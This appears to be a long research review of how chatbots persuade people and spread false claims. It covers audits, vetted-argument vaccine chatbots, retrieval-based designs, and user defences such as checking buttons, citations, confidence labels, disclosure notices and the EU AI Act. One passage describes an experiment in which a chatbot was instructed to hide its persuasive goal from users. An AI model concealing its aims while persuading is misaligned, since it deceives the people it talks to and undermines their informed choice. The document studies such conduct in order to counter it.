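Auditors choose their questions, so an audit's failure rate is a poor guide to how often real users get a false answer. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a week and fails a quarter of the time when someone asks about a false story. If one conversation in 2,000 raises such a story, 1,250 people a week get a bad answer. If one in 20 does, the number is 125,000. Google told NPR that the audit's questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That may be true, but only Google has the search records needed to check.

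Audits don't measure whether users believe a chatbot's false answers. A user might ignore a false answer, check it, or have already believed the claim. Experiments such as those by Jones and Costello show that LLMs can convince people of false claims, but the LLM was instructed to do so and the participants had agreed to a conversation. Someone who glances at a search summary may take in less, or may accept it without thinking.

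Small samples limit what an audit can show about a particular product. With 30 questions, a chatbot that would debunk 75% of such stories in the long run could easily score from about 60% to 90%. A ten-point gap between two chatbots in NPR's test may therefore be due to chance, especially since the questions came in pairs about the same story.

Most of these audits also used only English. In the UNESCO climate report, five models averaged 88.6% accuracy in English but 78.3% in Swahili, nearly doubling their error rate. Accuracy in the same report also depended heavily on the task. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly, but only 71% to 77% when they had to judge whether evidence supported a claim. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more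 than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, models averaged 33.8%, about the same as guessing. Persuasive conversations often involve questions like these last two kinds, so a test of simple facts will probably make a chatbot look safer than it is.

Audit results can also go out of date within days. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Anyone who repeated the same questions would see an improvement, even if the products handled new false stories no better. Operators testing their own chatbots should therefore keep some questions back and regularly add new ones. They can take these from objections in their conversation records, which would also show how often users raise each false claim.

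## Trials of chatbots limited to arguments checked by experts

General chatbots pick up false claims from their training text, their users and web pages. A retrieval chatbot that can send only vetted arguments avoids all three sources, so its accuracy depends on the people who vet the arguments and on how well it matches replies to users. Several teams built such chatbots during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a false claim about vaccines could do serious harm and the right answer could change within weeks.

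### Public worries, professional replies

Chalaguine and Hunter had earlier let the public supply both sides of the argument about university fees. For their 2021 vaccine chatbot they crowdsourced only the worries, because they thought the subject too sensitive for counterarguments that no health professional had checked. A popular myth, such as the fear that the vaccine causes infertility, could therefore be included only as a worry for the chatbot to answer, not as an argument for it to make.

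Chalaguine gave the results in her PyCon DE talk. The researchers recruited 300 people who had said they were very unlikely, somewhat unlikely, or neither likely nor unlikely to get the vaccine. Of these, 240 talked to the chatbot and 60 read arguments on a static web page. After the conversation, 20% of the chatbot group (48 people) were more willing to get vaccinated, and nobody was less willing. Some of the people who read the page moved from a negative answer to a neutral one, but none moved to a positive one.

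Random variation between people's first and second answers probably doesn't explain the result, because it would have gone in both directions. But some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and those who started at "very unlikely" had no lower answer to give. The comparison with the web page is weaker because the 20% includes people who moved only from unlikely to neutral. Some page readers did the same, and Chalaguine didn't give the total for the page. Nobody checked later whether the participants got vaccinated.

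The chatbot also changed during the trial. The researchers recruited people in batches of about 60, read each batch's conversations and added replies to any new worries, increasing the number of worries it covered from seven to about 20. When the chatbot didn't recognise a worry, it used one of three default arguments, and when it ran out of arguments, the conversation ended. In some conversations it used only the three defaults. It also couldn't answer questions, although many hesitant people mainly want information.

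### Whether choosing the questions matters

In France, Sacha Altay and colleagues had already tested a chatbot that avoided the problem of unrecognised messages by having people choose questions from a menu instead of typing. After each answer, users chose a follow-up question. The team wrote 51 answers from public sources, linked them to evidence and had several vaccination experts check them. The Communication Initiative's *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact on COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that 701 people took part in December 2020. About half used the chatbot for as long as they liked, and the rest read a 93-word text about how vaccines work.

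Among the 338 chatbot users, the number with a positive attitude to the vaccine rose from 145 to 199, and the number who refused to take it fell from 123 to 99. But one to two weeks later, the chatbot and control groups no longer differed clearly. The effect may have faded, or news coverage of the vaccination campaign may have persuaded the control group too. Altay and colleagues preferred the second explanation but couldn't rule out the first.

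*Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) repeated the experiment in the UK with 716 people who had described themselves as against the vaccines or neutral. The French chatbot might have worked because its users chose what to read, because they read far more than the control group, or because they could ask why they should trust the researchers. To find out whether choice mattered, Brand and Stafford gave everyone a statement about who had written the material, then four question-and-answer dialogues of 200 to 500 words each. Half of the participants chose their dialogues and the other half got random ones.

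| | France, chatbot | UK, chose dialogues | UK, random dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 338 | 357 | 359 |
| Refused the vaccine before | 36% | 54% | 53% |
| Refused the vaccine after | 29% | 47% | 42% |

Refusal fell by a similar amount in both countries, but choosing the dialogues made no clear difference. Stafford (2026), in *Understanding the reasons for vaccine hesitancy*, sums this up as "Engagement helped, not agency". The UK study had no group that read nothing, so its fall in refusal is less certain than the lack of a difference between its two groups. Most of the changes were modest. Of the 93 people who became more willing, 62 went from "no" to "undecided" and only six from "no" to "yes".

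These results are hard to reconcile with Chalaguine's finding that a chatbot beat a web page. Her chatbot replied to what people typed, while the UK dialogues appeared as plain text. Typing to something that answers may hold people's attention better than choosing from a menu, or the difference in her small study may have been due to chance. If a page works about as well, an operator worried about accuracy could publish the vetted arguments there and avoid the risk of a program choosing the wrong one.

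The French study also shows that errors in a small store would matter, because users pass on what the chatbot tells them. In the follow-up survey, 45% of the chatbot group said they had tried to convince other people of their position on the vaccines, and 72% of those had used information from the chatbot. So nearly a third of the group had passed on something from it.

### Keeping a large store up to date

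Johns Hopkins University and IBM launched VIRA, the Vaccine Information Resource Assistant, in July 2021. The chatbot answered questions from the public on a website and on WhatsApp. Johns Hopkins explains on the website that VIRA "cannot write a new response" and can only look up messages that the university's vaccine scientists have approved.

*Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the chatbot worked. A language model compared each message with a list of concerns, such as "Is the vaccine safe?", and picked the closest. The program then chose at random from several approved replies to that concern, each at most 280 characters long. If no concern was close enough, it sent a set reply. The list grew from 100 concerns to 181 as the team read incoming messages, because new variants and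 changes in official guidance kept raising new questions.

Checking the replies took a lot of work. If every concern had four replies, reading them all once at five minutes each would take about 60 hours, and the team would have to repeat at least part of that whenever the guidance changed. According to Johns Hopkins' *Vaccine Information Resource Assistant (VIRA) Conversation Corpus*, the project relied on free engineering from IBM, start-up money from Bloomberg Philanthropies, advertising credits from Meta and technical help from two other companies. VIRA held about 8,000 conversations in ten months. Use fell sharply, from about 6,300 messages in July 2021 to about 400 the following April in the data that Gretz and colleagues analysed. The experts' work did not shrink with the audience, because the stored replies needed the same corrections however many people used them.

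Weeks, Sangha and colleagues surveyed 58 young people and health workers about VIRA for *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot for Young Adults*. Although 88% found it easy to navigate, only half agreed that it had understood them well, and only 43% disagreed that it seemed too robotic. Health workers wanted longer answers that took account of what a person already knew. Nearly all the participants were already vaccinated, and the study did not test whether VIRA changed anyone's mind.

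Some of the stiffness came from the writing, which experts can improve without giving up control. In *Chatbot-Delivered COVID-19 Vaccine Communication Message Preferences of Young Adults*, Weeks, Cooper and colleagues showed 20 people different replies to the same questions. The participants preferred replies that acknowledged the worry and then gave a straightforward factual answer. Humour did badly, though one of VIRA's replies at launch had used it. Fierce Biotech's *No microchips here* reports that the chatbot added "Pinky swear!" after telling users that the vaccines would not change their DNA.

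### A correct reply for the wrong person

Checking arguments one by one can miss statements that are true for most people but dangerous for some. For example, "You can have the vaccine at any centre" may be dangerous advice for someone with a particular medical history. Fazzinga, Galassi and Torroni (2021) designed a system to deal with this problem, described in *An Argumentative Dialogue System for COVID-19 Vaccine Information*. They contrast it with Chalaguine and Hunter's work, saying that their own focus is "not on persuading the user but on offering correct information".

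Experts build an argument graph that contains facts about users and possible replies. Each fact supports some replies and rules out others. The program remembers every fact the user has given, whereas the university-fees chatbot looked only at the latest message. It sends a reply only if two conditions hold:

1. Something the user has said supports the reply.
2. The user has also ruled out every fact in the graph that would make the reply wrong.

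In the paper's example, a user with a latex allergy asks whether they can get vaccinated. The graph contains a suitable reply, that they can go to any vaccination site and stay for an hour's monitoring. But asthma or a previous severe allergic reaction would make that reply wrong, so the program asks about both before answering. If the user has asthma, it directs them to a hospital instead. If the user asks why, the program lists the facts that led to its answer and those that ruled out the alternative.

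In *A privacy-preserving dialogue system based on argumentation*, Fazzinga, Galassi and Torroni (2022) prove that if users don't contradict themselves, nothing they say later can overturn a reply that meets both conditions. The proof also assumes that the program interprets the user correctly. The researchers tested this part with a small set of sentences, some of which differed only by a "not". With one setting, 98% of the pairs that the program matched had the same meaning, and it found 87% of all such pairs. A stricter setting made no false matches but found only 60%. Missing a fact is less serious for this system than misunderstanding one, because the program will ask about a missed fact anyway, while a misunderstood one could lead to the wrong medical advice.

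The proof does not show that the experts' graph is correct. If the experts leave out a condition that makes a vaccine unsafe, the program will never check for it. The design may also make the chatbot less persuasive, since someone who wants to argue may not enjoy answering a medical questionnaire first. Fazzinga and colleagues evaluated the reasoning and the sentence matching, but not whether the system changed people's minds. Still, a persuasive chatbot could use the same method for the few arguments that depend on a user's health or finances, and reply to everything else immediately.

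### An approved argument that went out of date

One of the three default arguments in the 2021 vaccine chatbot was that if enough people got vaccinated to reach herd immunity, life could go back to normal. *Herd immunity* means that so many people are immune that an infection can no longer keep spreading. A simple formula gives the share of the population that has to be vaccinated:

```
share needed = (1 − 1/R) ÷ E
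```

R is the number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and E is the share of infections that the vaccine prevents. The formula ignores immunity from past infection and assumes that people mix evenly. The figures below are rounded, but they show how the argument aged:

| Situation | R | E | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original virus, early vaccine results | 3 | 90% | 74% |
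| More infectious variant, same vaccine | 5 | 90% | 89% |
| Delta variant, somewhat weaker protection | 6 | 80% | 104% |

With the original virus, herd immunity looked difficult but possible. By April 2021, estimates of the vaccination coverage it required had risen. Design Week's *Rehab designs chatbot experience to battle Covid vaccine hesitancy* quotes the makers of another vaccine chatbot as saying that some 90% of the UK population needed the vaccine. But the vaccination programme was then only for adults, and about a fifth of the population was under 18. A careful reviewer could have noticed that spring that even if every adult had agreed to be vaccinated, coverage would have stopped at around 80%.

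The Delta variant, which became dominant in the UK within weeks, pushed the required vaccination rate above 100% on these figures, so vaccination alone could not have stopped its spread. Protection against infection also faded within months. According to Healthcare IT News' *French researchers reveal chatbot skills to override vaccine hesitancy*, Portugal had fully vaccinated 81.5% of its people by late November 2021, one of the highest rates in Europe. Two months later, the Omicron variant caused the country's largest wave of infections.

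England lifted most of its legal limits on social contact in July 2021 without having reached herd immunity, largely because vaccination had made severe illness much rarer. The argument was right that vaccines would help people travel and meet friends again, but wrong that this would happen through herd immunity.

A fact-checker could easily have missed this. The argument contains no date or number that looks old, and because it begins with "if", it only implies that herd immunity is achievable. Herd immunity depends on vaccinated people not catching and spreading the virus, so the user whose friend's mother had caught COVID after her vaccination had given a reason to doubt the argument that the chatbot sent in reply.

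Brand and Stafford set a good example when they reused the French answers only five months later. They first added the news about rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine and had an independent epidemiologist check everything again. A team could make such updates easier by recording what each argument depends on. If the herd-immunity argument had carried the note "assumes that the vaccine prevents most infections", the team would have known to recheck it when the first reports about Delta appeared. A safer argument to use by default would have been that vaccination makes a person much less likely to end up in hospital, which stayed true through both variants.

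The herd-immunity argument may not have been very persuasive either. In the VIRA focus groups, most young participants disliked similar appeals, such as the warning that "we will not beat this pandemic any time soon" if people wait. Several found them judgemental, but health workers over 30 often preferred them.

### The vetted replies against ChatGPT

In 2024 Chalaguine compared her chatbot's replies with ChatGPT's. She took ten conversations from the 2021 trial, kept what the users had typed, and asked ChatGPT for a short argumentative reply to each message. For each of the 20 resulting conversations, 100 people in the UK rated how convincing the chatbot's arguments were, from 1 to 5. The raters did not know which system had written the arguments.

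The vetted replies averaged 3.68 and ChatGPT's 3.63. ChatGPT did better in only two of the ten pairs. Chalaguine called the averages more or less the same and was surprised that such a simple program had performed about as well as ChatGPT.

The choice of conversations helped the older, vetted chatbot. Chalaguine picked longer conversations and left out those in which the chatbot had used only its three default arguments, where ChatGPT would have had the biggest advantage. On the other hand, the selection included some users' complaints that the vetted chatbot had misunderstood them. The raters were judging other people's conversations, so the scores measure appeal more than persuasive effect. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since 2024.

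The comparison did not measure accuracy. In a separate study, doctors in Singapore asked ChatGPT 15 common questions about vaccine hesitancy. CIDRAP's *ChatGPT may help combat vaccine hesitancy, sexually transmitted infections* reports that the answers were accurate but somewhat incomplete. So obvious falsehoods probably didn't make ChatGPT less convincing in the comparison. The comparison suggests that, for common worries, an operator can have a health professional approve every sentence without making the replies noticeably less convincing.

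### LLMs that draw on an approved collection

An operator can now try to combine the two approaches by letting an LLM word its own replies but requiring it to take the content from an approved collection. This is a form of *retrieval-augmented generation*, and usually works as follows:

1. The program searches the collection for passages relevant to the user's message.
2. It gives the LLM those passages, with an instruction to use nothing else.
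3. The LLM writes a reply that fits the conversation.
4. In stricter versions, a second program compares each claim in the reply with the passages and blocks anything they don't support.

This should fix much of the stiffness and some of the gaps in coverage, since the LLM can recognise an unusual wording and combine several passages. The last step is also easier than open-ended fact-checking, because it is already clear where the evidence should be. But experts have approved only the passages, and the LLM can still change their meaning. Suppose an approved passage states that the HPV vaccine prevents about 90% of the cancers that HPV causes. An LLM shortening this might write that the vaccine "prevents 90% of cancers", which is badly wrong. It might also fill a gap with claims from its training data, or select true passages that mislead when put together. If the collection still contains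 the herd-immunity argument, the LLM will express it more fluently.

A chatbot that draws on good information can still give bad replies. The chatbot that made up a bacterium in *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* was the project's "wiki-bot", which drew on Wikipedia. Current LLMs follow a source far better, but an operator would still need to measure how often their own system departs from it.

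*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence of how much persuasion an operator would lose by staying close to approved text. The study randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK, whose children were or might have been unvaccinated against HPV, to one of four groups. One group saw nothing, one read official public health material for at least three minutes, and two talked to GPT-4o for at least as long. GPT-4o was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote in its usual style for one group and in short, conversational messages for the other, and was not restricted to approved sources in either.

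The table gives the effect on parents' intention to vaccinate as Cohen's *d*, the difference from the group that saw nothing, measured in standard deviations:

| | Words the parent received | Effect straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Official material | 589 to 680 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, usual style | 821 on average | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, conversational | 373 on average | 0.33 |

The official material did at least as well as an LLM with no restrictions on what it could write to each parent. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a clear effect, while the official material still had a modest one. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, but the results held when the researchers adjusted for this.

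Rule-based chatbots have sometimes changed behaviour as well as intentions. Sehgal and colleagues cite two randomised trials in China, in which one chatbot increased pneumococcal vaccination and another increased HIV self-testing. Those chatbots were part of larger health services, so their arguments may not account for all of the increase.

Sehgal's trial did not measure accuracy as an outcome, and the COVID-19 trials did not compare restricted and unrestricted LLMs. In a direct test, researchers would give one group an LLM restricted to an approved collection, another group the same LLM unrestricted, and a third group the collection itself as a web page. They would then check the claims in every conversation and measure opinions again some weeks later.

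Until an operator has results like these for their own chatbot, they could use the LLM only to choose the most suitable vetted argument, which the chatbot would send word for word. The LLM would recognise far more worries than the simple classifier of 2021, and an expert would still have read every sentence before a user did. However, the LLM could still choose an unsuitable argument, and the replies would be as stiff as VIRA's.

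## Whether users can protect themselves with checking tools, warnings and training

Vetting a chatbot's arguments protects users only if the operator arranges it. Otherwise, users have to judge the claims themselves, and Hackenburg's 2026 study showed that they are poor at noticing false ones. Links, labels, notices and lessons might help, but most experiments on them measure how much users trust the chatbot or how persuasive it is. Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean fewer false beliefs, because someone who distrusts every reply will reject the true ones too.

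### A button for checking

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) reports an experiment in which 477 people tried an AI health assistant that gave false information. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), participants thought they were helping to test a new product. Each chose one sample question and got an incorrect answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

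The assistant was highly conversational with some participants and much less so with others. People found the false information more credible when it came from the conversational version. According to Liao and Sundar, the conversational style made participants less likely to think of the assistant as a machine that can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Stiff replies like VIRA's may therefore have the small advantage of keeping users on their guard.

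Liao and Sundar also varied the help people got with checking. One group got none, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who used the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked when they had the choice.

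People who chose to click may have been more suspicious already, so the optional button probably explains only part of the benefit. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but few operators would want to interrupt every reply with one. All of the assistant's answers were wrong, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have done well. The experiment therefore can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones.

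### Links to sources

Many chatbots already link to their sources. A link helps only if the user opens it and the page shows whether the claim is true.

In everyday use, people rarely open the sources that AI summaries cite. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

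Participants in experiments check citations more often, but still not much. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked the citations for 9.8% of the answers that had any, and 42% checked at least once. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even then, the students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate of the nine. Their satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were poor.

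People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time. Both results could be right, since someone who checks one answer a month can truthfully say they check some of the time.

Opening the link may not settle the matter either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six chatbots cited sources in 85% to 98% of their replies when asked to, but those that cited most often were not reliably the most accurate. Estimates of how often sources support the claims vary widely. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven LLMs were not fully supported by their sources. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*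 (2026) cites another in which about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked enough support.

Part of the gap comes from counting whole responses in one study and single claims in the other. If 11% of claims lack support, and these failures are independent, a response with ten claims would be fully supported 31% of the time (0.89¹⁰). The other 69% of such responses would contain at least one unsupported claim, and that share is in the middle of the first study's range.

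The problem is worse on difficult subjects. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three LLMs on unsolved questions in biomedical research and examined 4,649 citations that led to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47% and did not support it in 16%. A user who checked only that the paper existed would have missed these problems.

Checking every claim would also take too long. The most persuasive conversations in Hackenburg's 2025 study contained about 22 checkable claims. A user who spent two minutes on each would need about 45 minutes, whereas the average conversation in that study lasted nine minutes.

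Spot checks are more realistic. If 30% of a chatbot's claims are false, as in those conversations, a user who properly checks three at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim (1 − 0.7³). Finding one wouldn't correct the other false claims, but it could change how the user treats the chatbot. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who learned that an LLM had been wrong four times became much harder to mislead. Spot checks work less well against paltering, because a user can follow a link and confirm that a statement is true without learning what the chatbot left out.

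### Confidence labels

A label on a chatbot's answer takes no effort to use. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. Most participants also saw a label, such as "high confidence", "30%" or a row of source icons. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so a wrong answer could carry a high-confidence label.

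Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence label of some kind, the averages were:

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Correct answer | 3.77 |
| Incorrect answer | 3.62 |

A high-confidence label raised an answer's perceived accuracy about as much as being correct did, and both effects were small. The label had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so on average a wrong answer labelled high-confidence would have seemed about as accurate as a right one labelled low-confidence. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer affected their trust. Those who learned that it was wrong lowered their trust by an average of 1.4 points.

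Even a well-calibrated confidence label may confuse people. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Labels could be especially misleading for popular false arguments, because an LLM trained on thousands of repetitions of a myth may give it a high confidence score.

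### Notices about the AI and its purpose

Telling people that an AI wrote an argument does little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no clear difference.

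Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested notices in live chatbot conversations with 1,500 UK adults. A newer LLM, GPT-5.6 Terra, used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 political positions on which Hackenburg's chatbots had been especially persuasive. It was instructed to hide this goal. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both labelling the content as AI-generated. A third also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its goal.

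| Notice | Average rise in support for the position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| AI-generated, with aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The first notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a notice, said so afterwards. Telling people the chatbot's aim roughly halved the effect. People in that group argued back more in their minds, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot.

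The researchers measured support for policies, so the result doesn't show whether people rejected the chatbot's false claims more often than its true ones. Such a notice could make an accurate vaccine chatbot less persuasive too. Participants also disapproved more of the campaign's methods and favoured tougher penalties for it, so operators have a reason not to show the notice voluntarily.

Part of the effect may have come from the order to conceal the goal, which would make almost anyone suspicious. If an operator gave no such order, the notice would be less alarming and possibly less effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to these notices.

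### Teaching people to spot bad arguments

Training could help users when a chatbot carries no useful warning. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, an LLM chatbot that questions people about faulty arguments from US presidential debates. In one example, someone argues that a candidate is unfit for office because his friend was involved in scandals. LFTutor separates the claim (the candidate is unfit) from the evidence (his friend's scandals) and the faulty assumption connecting them (a friend's scandals show that the candidate is incompetent).

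The learner defends the argument, and LFTutor handles each message in four steps:

1. It checks whether the learner has made a new point. If the learner is only repeating an earlier one, it asks for a new example or assumption.
2. It works out whether the learner wants an explanation, has given no evidence, has left out the connecting assumption, or has made a complete but faulty argument.
3. It chooses one response to match: explaining the flaw, asking for evidence, challenging the assumption or refuting the argument.
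4. A second LLM checks that the reply does this, and LFTutor rewrites it if it doesn't.

Shi and colleagues first tested LFTutor in 1,000 conversations with an LLM playing the learner. LFTutor held its position in 88% of them, compared with 9% for the same underlying model given a simple instruction to teach. Twenty people then debated with both versions. They rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5 and the simpler version's at 3.35.

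These scores describe the teaching but don't show whether anyone learned to spot fallacies. Researchers could measure that by testing learners on unfamiliar arguments some weeks later, including sound ones to check whether the training had simply made them suspicious of arguments in general. LFTutor's refusal to give way could also teach learners something false if it mistook a sound argument for a fallacy.

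Other kinds of training have produced more direct evidence. Researchers at the University of Oulu tested Forty, a chatbot that helps people practise resisting health misinformation, with 65 participants. The university's *AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation* reports that Forty increased their resistance more than reading about the subject or writing essays did. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a small amount of teaching about AI gave people some protection.

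In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about AI by playing an LLM in training. Afterwards they showed signs of resisting manipulative persuasion, but viewed ethical recommendations from an AI more favourably, which is better than distrusting AI in general. They also knew more about AI, but how much they had learned did not predict how well they resisted persuasion, so it's unclear why the training worked.

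Practising with an AI can also leave people less able to judge news without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real over a month. Discussing items with an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average during those sessions, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason to test people without the AI before calling a lesson successful.

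Lessons in reasoning are most useful against faults that fact-checking each claim would miss. Someone who has learned to look for a missing assumption might ask how many of the ten million vaccinated older people in the earlier example would have died anyway. The same lesson wouldn't help with a false statistic in an otherwise sound argument.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) says this duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. The provider is broadly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, so a campaign that builds a chatbot on another company's LLM may well count as the provider.

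The EU amended the Act just before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendment appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later. It postponed several duties, but according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it left the transparency rules largely unchanged. One exception is the duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, this duty applies from 2 December 2026 to systems already in use before August.

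The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to do so. It has applied since 2 February 2025, the date Agent Liability EU gives for the Act's original prohibitions, and the amendment did not change it.

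Neither rule requires a chatbot's arguments to be true. A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still claim that ginger cures cancer. The manipulation ban might apply if an operator deliberately used that claim to turn patients away from chemotherapy, because the harm could be severe. It is much less likely to cover an honest operator whose chatbot repeats a myth about digestion, or a false statistic that slightly increases someone's support for tuition fees. Other laws, such as those on advertising and defamation, forbid some false statements but don't impose a general duty to argue accurately.

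The disclosure duty also closely resembles the notice that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest regulators look instead to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors but don't cover chatbots.

### Who does the checking

All these measures leave much of the checking to users, who are the least able to do it. A reviewer can check a stored argument in five minutes, before anyone sees it. If 10,000 users each spent two minutes checking it instead, that would take about 333 hours in total, and many would still get it wrong. Even the specialists in *DeepFact* made many mistakes when they worked alone. Users also have the least reason to check a popular myth, because they may already believe it. An operator who can check arguments therefore shouldn't rely on a warning label instead.

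Some operators take no care to keep their chatbots from misleading users, and others want to mislead. Expert vetting doesn't protect the people who use these chatbots, so they need some protection of their own. They may never get help afterwards. Costello and colleagues found that a corrective conversation can reverse the effect of false arguments, but that helps only if someone knows the user was misled. Strangers also can't add a Community Note to a private chat.

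This defence works better for training and independent checking tools than for links, labels and notices, which usually come from the operator. A careless operator may link to pages that don't support the chatbot's claims, and a dishonest one can describe a persuasive chatbot as neutral. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that notices of a chatbot's purpose should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could then compare the notice with the chatbot's instructions, which users normally can't see.
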